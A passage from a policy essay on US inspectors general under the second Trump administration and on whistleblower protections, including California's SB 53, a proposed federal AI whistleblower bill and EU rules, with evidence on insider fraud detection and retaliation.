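Cuffari had more success at Homeland Security. His office had been investigating a $220 million advertising campaign about deportation, which the department ran under its secretary, Kristi Noem. In a letter of 2 March 2026, he told Congress that Noem and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office's work. He enclosed a reply in which the department's top lawyer urged him not to discuss the matter with Congress. Members of both parties pressed Noem about the campaign and the obstruction when she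 testified, and Trump then dismissed her in connection with the campaign. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* suggests that Cuffari may have succeeded because the White House already wanted her to go.

Rocque and Cuffari both reported obstruction to people who had the power to act, with opposite results. The cases differed in whether anyone acted on the report, which is the fifth premise.

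Congress can put more pressure on a department through its funding than through a hearing. When the Department of Commerce threatened to withhold records from its inspector general, Congress used the funding of the department's legal office as leverage, and the department backed down. Legislators can do this without understanding the records, as long as they know that officials are refusing to hand them over.

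### Replacements and changed output

By spring 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees as inspectors general, several of whom had close ties to the administration. Cheryl Mason, for example, had been a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before she became his department's inspector general. The council of inspectors general later chose her as its leader.

Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump removed as inspector general at the Interior Department, argues in The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs* that some replacements have joined in the work they should be checking. T. March Bell at Health and Human Services threatened to cut off Medicaid funding for state fraud units and praised the president's leadership in his letters. Anthony D'Esposito at the Department of Labor and the acting secretary signed a joint directive demanding that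 banks freeze nearly $1 billion in unspent unemployment funds. Greenblatt has an obvious grievance, but his objection is sound. If the freeze turns out to be unlawful, it will be hard for D'Esposito's office to report that credibly. Employees may also hesitate to confide in an inspector general who publicly supports the administration's agenda, which would weaken the second premise and the later ones.

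But political ties haven't always made an inspector general passive. D'Esposito also investigated Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer over alleged travel fraud and improper grants, and her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned. Executive Functions calls it puzzling that the White House allowed the investigation.

At the Defense Department, an acting inspector general with support from Congress was bolder than his Senate-confirmed successor, although confirmation might be expected to strengthen an inspector general. Steven Stebbins, a career official serving in the acting role, completed a report that strongly criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the "Signalgate" affair, in which officials discussed military plans on a messaging app. Leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the report. His successor, Platte Moring, froze a staff proposal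 to evaluate the targeting of military strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. Moring wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become "highly political".

Output has fallen too. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports than their average for the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026). Staff losses could account for much of this, and a long government shutdown fell in the same period. The totals don't show whether the offices are avoiding sensitive subjects. An office could issue its usual number of audits by covering routine matters such as travel receipts without ever investigating the secretary, so decisions such as Moring's are better evidence of avoidance than the totals are.

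### Should a president be able to dismiss a watchdog?

The constitutional argument for letting presidents dismiss inspectors general starts from accountability to voters. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that subordinates must be removable so that they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". America First Legal, a conservative legal group, applied this principle to inspectors general in a brief for Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation.

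Inspectors general have considerable power because they can access records and choose whom to investigate, and a long inquiry can ruin a career even if it finds nothing. They aren't elected, so if the president couldn't dismiss one who was lazy, biased or vindictive, voters would have no direct way to correct the problem, and the president could truthfully say he couldn't fix it. An overseer who can't judge the agency's work may be equally unable to judge the inspector general's audits. Protected tenure would then leave the public dependent on an expert it couldn't check or replace.

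Some inspectors general are bad at their jobs. In Brookings' *Who is watching the watchdogs?*, a former inspector general recalls a few colleagues who lacked the skill or temperament for the work, and others who stopped making hard decisions. Their peers don't reliably deal with them. The council's Integrity Committee handles allegations against inspectors general, but the Government Accountability Office found in June 2026 that it often failed to follow its own procedures (also covered in Newhouse 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). Cuffari stayed in office even after the panel of peers recommended that Biden consider removing him.

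The case for protected tenure also begins with voters, who can't punish a president for abuses they never hear about. An inspector general's reports are one way they find out. The president may have the most to lose from a report, and being able to dismiss inspectors general at will lets the president remove the person writing it. Since inspectors general can only make recommendations, a bad one with protected tenure would do less harm than a bad regulator with the same protection. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* also disputed the majority's history, noting that the Constitution has no general clause on removing officials and that early views on the question varied.

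Letting presidents dismiss inspectors general freely could also make the reports less valuable. In Public Domain's *Profiles of the Purge*, Greenblatt predicts that a Democratic president would dismiss Trump's inspectors general and install Democratic loyalists. A legislator who can't check an audit relies partly on the auditor's reputation for neutrality. If each party appoints its own auditors, legislators from the other party will have good reason to disbelieve them.

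The accountability argument is strong for an inspector general's powers to seek warrants and make arrests, which can directly harm people, but much weaker for the work of reading records and reporting to Congress. The Act gives both jobs to the same official, which makes the argument hard to apply to the office as a whole.

### Proposals for reform

Congress could allow the president to remove inspectors general only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Courts would then have a better reason to reinstate one who was dismissed, because the president could not repeat the dismissal after 30 days without a valid cause. *Slaughter* makes such a law risky, though courts might still uphold it. Before that decision, the Court recognised an exception to the president's removal power for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Inspectors general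 arguably fit that description because the law forbids them to run programmes, but it is unclear whether the exception would survive a challenge.

The Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*. Government Executive reports that Fernando Laguarda, a law professor, thinks inspectors general might still gain protection under *Cook*. But the Court relied on the Federal Reserve's distinct historical tradition, and inspectors general would struggle to claim a similar one, since Reagan removed them within a few years of the Act's passage.

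Moving the offices into Congress would avoid much of this difficulty. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office already works this way. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the law gives Congress the power to remove them for cause after a hearing. Just Security favours a similar arrangement for inspectors general but acknowledges the drawbacks. Some inspectors general can now open files directly on their agency's computer systems, but after a move they might have to request them. They would probably also lose their powers of search and arrest, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

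Moving an inspector general's office to Congress would protect it from the president by making it less a part of the agency it oversees. Losing the power to conduct criminal investigations might be acceptable if another agency took them over. The loss of closeness to the agency would be harder to repair, because employees may talk less freely to investigators from Congress.

Greenblatt has considered an automatic cut to an agency's funding if the president improperly dismisses its inspector general. He recognises that this would give a president who wanted to shrink the agency another reason to dismiss its inspector general. Allison Lerner, a former head of the council, wants Congress to fund the council directly instead of through contributions from its members. That would simplify its finances, but it might not have prevented the crisis of 2025, when the White House withheld money that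 Congress had approved.

House Republicans, by contrast, want to abolish the council. In July 2026 a committee approved a bill to do so, H.R. 9725, whose supporters cited the failures of the Integrity Committee. In POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*, fifteen former inspectors general oppose the bill, arguing that it would consolidate control of oversight within the Executive Office of the President.

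The succession rule in force since 2022 has worked better than the notice rule. When an inspector general's post falls vacant, the deputy normally takes over. The president may choose someone else, but only from among senior staff of inspectors general's offices, and must give Congress specific reasons. Executive Functions finds that Trump has generally complied, so career officials run most of the offices that lack a confirmed leader. A president can still dismiss an inspector general, but dismissal is less useful when an ally from outside can't immediately take over. The president can still nominate that ally for the permanent post, and then only the Senate can refuse.

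## What whistleblower laws protect and what disclosures have uncovered

Inspectors general rely on employees who are willing to talk, and those employees will want to know whether the law can protect them from a manager's revenge. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that the law forbids an employer to punish. Whistleblower laws specify what the report must concern, how sure the employee must be, who must receive it, and what the employee must prove if the employer retaliates. An employee who correctly reports wrongdoing can lose protection by telling the wrong person.

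### Federal employees in the United States

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian employees of the US government who report that officials have broken a law or regulation, abused their authority, seriously mismanaged their work or grossly wasted public money. It also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal. Disagreement with a lawful policy isn't enough by itself, so an economist who thinks a tariff is bad policy isn't protected for saying so.

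The law protects employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they can't prove it. The test is whether a disinterested person who knew the same facts could have reached the same conclusion. An engineer who reports a cracked weld is still protected if X-rays later show that the weld was sound, as long as a disinterested person with the same information could have concluded that it was cracked.

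A federal employee may take a disclosure to an unusually wide range of recipients, including a supervisor, an inspector general, Congress or a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbids the release or the information is classified. In 2003, shortly after the Transportation Security Administration warned of a hijacking plot, air marshal Robert MacLean learned that the agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. He told a reporter, members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan. It later fired him for releasing sensitive information. The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean in 2015 because the agency's own regulations, not a statute, prohibited the release.

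Congress amended the Act in 2012 to override court rulings that had denied protection to employees who complained to the supervisor responsible for the wrong, repeated something already known, or found the problem during their normal duties. The exclusion for normal duties was especially damaging in technical work, since safety inspectors, for example, usually discover dangers while doing their jobs. The amendments also protect employees who report that officials are censoring research or technical information in a way that breaks the law or hides a serious danger.

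### The contributing factor test

A manager who wants to punish a whistleblower can often cite another reason. For example, an agency might dismiss an auditor two months after she reports a fraud and cite three late arrivals. If she had to prove that her report was the main reason, she would probably lose, because only her manager knows the real motive.

Under the 1989 Act, she has less to prove. She must show that her disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, meaning that it played some part, however small. She can do so by showing that the manager knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. For example, it might show that it had dismissed other auditors with the same record of lateness who had never reported anything.

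Courts don't attach a number to "clear and convincing", but it requires much more than showing that something is more likely than not. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance the agency would have dismissed the auditor anyway, the agency would win under the ordinary civil standard but lose under this one. Congress has used the same test in other laws, including the one that protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that such an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

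### Intelligence staff

The 1989 Act doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, whose employees work largely with classified information. A separate 1998 law lets them take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If it doesn't, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow the head's instructions for contacting the committees securely.

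The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act did not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive forbade it in 2012 and Congress followed with a statute in 2014, but employees generally can't enforce either one in court.

The 2019 complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine took this route. Atkinson, the inspector general whom Trump later dismissed, found it urgent and credible. But the route also ran through the acting director of national intelligence, who worked for Trump. He held the complaint back because Justice Department lawyers advised him that it didn't meet the definition of an urgent concern. The employee had followed every step, but Congress received the complaint about six weeks after the filing, and only after Atkinson told the committees that it existed.

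### The European directive

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, transport, the environment, public health, financial services and data protection. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, so the directive can also protect someone who reports an employer for using a loophole. The directive doesn't cover classified information or affect member states' responsibility for national security.

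It covers many more kinds of people than American laws usually do. Besides current and former employees, it protects job applicants, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff, and colleagues who help someone report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it, but their motive is irrelevant.

The directive sets up three kinds of reporting:

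- **Internal:** Employers with at least 50 workers must have a channel for reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done about it.
- **External:** A whistleblower may go to a public authority without trying the employer first. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
- **Public:** A whistleblower may go to the press or the public if an external report has brought no appropriate action in time. He or she may skip the earlier steps if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authority seems likely to ignore the report or expose the whistleblower to retaliation.

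The burden of proof shifts to the employer sooner than in the United States. Once whistleblowers show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report caused the harm unless the employer proves otherwise.

The two systems also treat disclosures to the press differently. MacLean could go straight to a reporter, whereas a European official in his position would have to show that the danger was imminent or that the authorities were unlikely to help. The European rule gives people who understand the work a chance to correct a mistaken report before it causes alarm, but it can also give a guilty employer months of warning.

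### Paying whistleblowers

A ban on retaliation leaves a whistleblower, at best, no worse off than before. Some laws go further and offer money.

One whistleblower law is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who cheated the Union army. It lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, anyone who has defrauded the government. The whistleblower files the suit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it declines and the whistleblower wins alone. If a contractor overcharged the government by $10 million and had to pay $30 million, a whistleblower whose case the department took over would receive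 between $4.5 million and $7.5 million.

These suits have uncovered wrongdoing that an outsider would struggle to find. Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, found serious manufacturing failures at a plant in Puerto Rico, including different drugs mixed in the same bottle. She warned the company, which made her redundant, and then she sued. In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million in criminal and civil penalties, and Eckard received about $96 million. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits. The Justice Department reported a record of more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act that year, including cases that the government started without a whistleblower.

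The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs a newer programme under a 2010 law. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to SEC figures cited by Beri and Baker, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Most people who send a tip are unlikely to be paid. In fiscal year 2024 the commission awarded about $255 million to 47 people and received nearly 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people.

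Money seems to matter to some whistleblowers, but less than one might expect. Financial incentives played a part in 27% of the famous cases in Beri and Baker's sample, although rewards were rarely available. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have some moral motive. A reward tied to the size of a fraud might tempt an insider to wait while the fraud grows. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in the sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few of them could have expected a reward, so this doesn't show whether rewards cause delay.

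### The challenge to private suits

The Constitution may not allow private people to sue on the government's behalf. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Mizelle, dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer and several insurers of exaggerating patients' illnesses to get higher Medicare payments. Mizelle reasoned that anyone who sues for the United States exercises executive power and so must be a properly appointed officer, which Zafirov was not.

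The government and Zafirov appealed, and the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia heard the case in December 2025. Four other federal appeals courts had already upheld such suits. Defenders of the suits point out that the first Congress passed several laws of this kind, that a whistleblower handles one case and holds no lasting post, and that the Justice Department can take over a suit or ask a court to dismiss it. These are good arguments, but *Trump v. Slaughter* may have strengthened the challenge, because the majority treated suing on behalf of the United States as an executive power.

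The SEC's scheme doesn't have this problem because the commission itself decides whether to bring a case. Congress could replace private suits with a similar scheme, but whistleblowers would then be unable to continue alone when officials aren't interested. Being able to continue is valuable if the officials have failed to understand the evidence.

### Danger that breaks no law

None of these rewards would help an engineer who thinks an AI model is dangerous but knows of no fraud. The False Claims Act requires a false claim on public money, and the SEC pays for violations of securities law. Legal protection is also patchy. A government engineer could report a substantial and specific danger under the 1989 Act, but most advanced AI models come from private companies, and the Act doesn't cover their employees.

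In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of his shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal acts, but the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

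Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), a group of experts whom California's governor had asked for advice, take up the second complaint in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be risky without breaking any law. They suggest that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. They also warn that covering contractors and other outsiders would improve accountability but raise developers' costs by requiring more reporting channels.

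Legislators have two ways to protect employees who report dangers that break no law. They can extend whistleblower protection to reports of danger, as Congress did for federal staff, or they can make it illegal to ignore the danger, so that ordinary whistleblower laws apply. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its new whistleblower protection is narrow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies only to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", at a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments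 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger that comes from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that drove hundreds of users into delusions one at a time wouldn't qualify, because no single incident would be large enough.

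The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief and may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. As in federal employees' cases, the employee must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

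For everyone else at the company, the most useful part of SB 53 is probably outside its whistleblower chapter, in the requirement that larger developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. Such a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own policy, as in the example from Bommasani and colleagues. An older California statute protects any employee who reports a legal violation, so an engineer on the billing team would be protected for reporting that the company skipped a promised safety test. But SB 53 would not protect the same engineer for reporting a deadly danger that the framework never mentioned.

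Nobody yet knows how often employees use these rights. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year from January 2027.

### The federal bill and European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect many more people in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with members of both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control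 both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal the technology, and a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could take these reports to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. The bill would offer no rewards, but a whistleblower who proved retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

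Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the phrase about an appropriate response. As the bill stands, a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. Giving a company credit when it is already fixing the problem has some merit, but an employee would have to judge the company's response before knowing whether the law applied, and neither the bill nor past cases define "appropriate".

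They also point out that whistleblower laws may not cover the staff of outside evaluators, because these staff work for the evaluator and not the developer. This could affect people such as the METR team inside Anthropic, who see as much as many employees do.

The European rules come closest to covering everyone. Bommasani and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act builds on the 2019 directive, and since August 2026 the directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger may be a breach. An employee who reports a danger wholly outside those duties would still be unprotected.

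The table applies the three sets of rules to people who might learn of such a danger.

| Who learns of the danger | SB 53's protection for reporting a danger | Federal bill, if passed | EU rules, if the danger involves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who manages the risk of safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee in another job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Former employee | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
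| Independent contractor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | Probably not | Yes, if the evaluator is a contractor or supplier |

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have protected the 2024 letter, because neither lists the public as a recipient. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent, much as the European directive does. They also propose that courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, which would require the employer to disprove it. Such a presumption might matter in cases like that of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she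 denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

Other states and Congress are still deciding what to do. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in it. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that includes them, according to Tam's *United States*. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require large developers to protect whistleblowers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) warns that the bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting.

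### How much insiders detect

Whether better protection would close the expertise gap depends partly on how much insiders find. The best evidence comes from fraud cases, where investigators can often trace how the fraud came to light.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 study, *Occupational Fraud 2024*, covered 1,921 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Slightly more than half the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 22% of the frauds. In the three previous studies, tips exposed between 40% and 43% of frauds.

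The examiners chose which cases to describe, and the study can include only frauds that somebody detected and investigated. It shows that tips matter a great deal among known frauds, but it would contain hardly any examples of a kind of fraud that auditors are bad at finding and employees are afraid to report.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied larger cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, mostly from shareholder lawsuits, and traced who first exposed each one. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). No single group came close to a majority, which weakens the case for relying on insiders alone.

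The same study offers some of the best evidence that rewards lead employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often sue under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. Companies in both groups had plenty of knowledgeable employees, so a shortage of them is unlikely to explain the gap. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, though, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

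These cases are also only allegations. Shareholders sue when they expect to recover money, and some companies settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. The sample leaves out small companies and dangers that never affected a share price.

Most employees who report a problem tell someone inside the organisation, and those reports rarely become public. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of more than a million internal reports from a company that runs reporting hotlines for American firms. A busy hotline might mean that a company has many problems, or that its employees trust the hotline. Stubben and Welch found that a typical increase in use (one standard deviation) went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

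That fits the view that internal reports let managers fix problems early, but it doesn't prove it. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and commit fewer wrongs. Lawsuits and settlements measure only the wrongs that someone outside the company discovered, so the number of lawsuits would also fall if a hotline helped managers hide problems better.

All three studies leave out undetected wrongdoing, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales later found a way to estimate how much of it there is. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who examined them closely. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) assumes that these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, so any extra frauds found among them would normally have stayed hidden. It estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The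 true share could be lower, since the new auditors probably missed some frauds too.

If employees expose 17% of the frauds that come to light, and only a third come to light, then employees expose about 6% of all frauds at large companies. This is a rough guess because the two figures come from different samples. It also leaves out wrongdoing that managers quietly corrected after an internal report, and frauds that nobody attempted for fear that a colleague would report them.

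## Retaliation and the bodies meant to remedy it

Fear of punishment probably keeps some employees from reporting the frauds they see. Retaliation means harming someone for making a disclosure, and only the motive separates it from ordinary discipline. A manager might transfer an engineer to a distant office because she reported a fault, because the office needed an engineer, or for both reasons, and the transfer order would read the same in each case. Investigators therefore have to infer the motive from the timing, the paperwork and how the manager treated other engineers.

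Timing can mislead the bodies that review retaliation complaints. A manager can wait a year before retaliating, so that the connection to the report looks weak. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work can report something trivial first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation.

Sometimes the dispute is less about the agency's motive than about whether the law protects the disclosure. *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter* (Mehta, 2026) reports that fifteen Environmental Protection Agency employees filed complaints after the agency suspended them. They had signed a public "declaration of dissent" against the administration's policies. If the declaration only disagreed with lawful policies, whistleblower law may not protect them, even if the agency suspended them for signing it.

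### From a bad appraisal to a criminal charge

Federal law forbids officials to take, withhold or threaten a "personnel action" because of a protected disclosure. Personnel actions include decisions on promotion, transfer, pay, training and performance ratings, orders to undergo a psychiatric examination, and any other significant change in duties or working conditions. The ban doesn't cover every kind of mistreatment at work, and colleagues who stop speaking to a whistleblower are probably not breaking the law.

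The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) surveys federal employees and hears their appeals against discipline. The table gives some results from MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). The percentages are shares of the employees who believed management had punished or threatened them for a report in the previous year.

| Form of retaliation experienced | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by coworkers or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% |
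| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Denial of promotion | 18.5% | 38.9% |
| Demotion | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Suspension | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Dismissal | 0.7% | 8.9% |

The most common forms of retaliation are among the hardest to prove, because shunning leaves no paperwork and a manager can nearly always find something to criticise in an appraisal. Only about 400 people answered these questions in 2010, so each figure could be wrong by about five percentage points, but some of the increases are larger than that. The Board found the figure for dismissals odd because the survey went only to current employees, so anyone who reported being dismissed must have won the job back or found another one in government.

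Staff who handle secrets can't do their jobs without a security clearance, so losing it can be worse for them than a suspension. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the Board may not review the merits of a clearance decision. Congress later banned retaliatory revocations but left their review mostly to officials inside the executive branch.

The worst retaliation goes beyond employment. Of the 30 famous whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, at least four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Others have faced prosecution.

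### Thomas Drake and the Pentagon's inspector general

In 2001 Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He came to believe that the agency had rejected a cheaper system with better privacy protections and was wasting more than a billion dollars on a surveillance programme called Trailblazer. He also believed that it was illegally spying on Americans. He told the NSA's inspector general, congressional investigators and his superiors.

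In 2002 three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine Trailblazer. Drake didn't sign the complaint, because he still worked at the agency, but he became an important source for the inquiry. The inspector general's classified report of December 2004 supported much of the criticism.

Drake later spoke to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. He said he gave her only unclassified information. In November 2007 the FBI searched his home while looking for the source of a *New York Times* story about warrantless wiretapping. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including keeping classified documents illegally, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed in June 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and community service.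 By then he had lost his career in intelligence and was working in an Apple shop.

John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had passed Drake's name to the Justice Department and that officials had destroyed documents that could have helped Drake's defence. In 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers, found the allegation of document destruction credible enough to call for an investigation. If Crane is right about the name, the office that was supposed to protect a confidential source helped prosecutors find a suspect. However, Drake had also talked to the press, and the government maintained that it prosecuted him for keeping documents and making false statements to the FBI. The case therefore doesn't prove that using the official channel was enough to ruin him.

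A whistleblower's identity is hard to keep secret even when everyone handling the report behaves well. Inspectors general told MSPB that managers often work out who made a report from circumstantial evidence, such as how few people knew the facts. One suggested that whistleblowers write anonymously and list many possible witnesses, including themselves. Another advised people in small groups to let the inspector general reveal their names, because retaliation is easier to prove if the manager definitely knew about their report. The Board also asked the inspectors general what they would tell someone they cared about who was thinking of making a disclosure. Many would encourage it, but most added a warning about the consequences.

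### How often it happens

Estimates of the rate of retaliation range from under 1% to about two thirds, mainly because they cover different groups of people. Several rates can be calculated from the Board's 2010 survey alone. About 42,000 federal employees answered it, and 11% had seen evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. About two thirds of those employees reported it. About 43% of those who reported it became known as the source, and 36% of that group perceived a reprisal or a threat of one. Assuming that managers punished only people they had identified, that is about 15% of everyone who reported wrongdoing, but only about 1% of everyone who answered the survey.

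The 36% had barely changed from 37% in 1992. But in 2010, 44% of the employees known to have reported something said that nothing had happened to them as a result. In a 1980 survey, 55% had said the same and about 11% had received credit from management, according to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

A later series counts witnesses as well as victims, so a dozen employees could report the same incident. MSPB's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) found that 8.1% of all employees had experienced or observed retaliation against a whistleblower in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021.

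Beri and Baker's retaliation rate of 57% to 67% is high partly because their cases are famous. A manager who fires a whistleblower is more likely to make the news than one who thanks the employee and fixes the problem. The lower figure counts the 17 whistleblowers who clearly suffered retaliation, and the upper one adds three unclear cases. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of the sample and helped those of 17% to 30%. The Board's surveys understate retaliation because they miss most people who lost their jobs or resigned, although some respondents may have mistaken ordinary discipline for retaliation.

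Official findings of retaliation are rarer still. The inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security, led by Joseph Cuffari, investigates retaliation complaints from the department's employees. Washington Examiner's *The DHS watchdog enabling corruption* calculates from the office's reports to Congress that it reviewed 3,144 such complaints from fiscal year 2019 to 2025 and confirmed 11, or 0.35%. The piece is by two former employees of a department contractor, who put the rate at other federal watchdogs at 3% to 8%, according to Newsmax's *GAO Probes DHS Watchdog Over Whistleblower Cases* (2026). GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* also found 11 confirmed cases, but out of the 73 that the inspector general's office had opened and closed from fiscal year 2018 to 2025, or 15%.

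Most of the gap between 0.35% and 15% comes from complaints that the office never fully investigated. Many of these may have been weak or not covered by the law, but an office that ignored good complaints would have the same low rate. The comparison with other watchdogs counts against Cuffari's office if they all count complaints the same way.

### Whether to report

A simple rule can represent an insider's decision. Let *m* be the moral value that the insider places on speaking up whatever happens next. Let *p* be the chance that the report leads to action and *B* the benefit of that action, as the insider sees it. Let *r* be the chance of retaliation and *C* its cost to the insider. The insider reports if

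*m* + *pB* > *rC*

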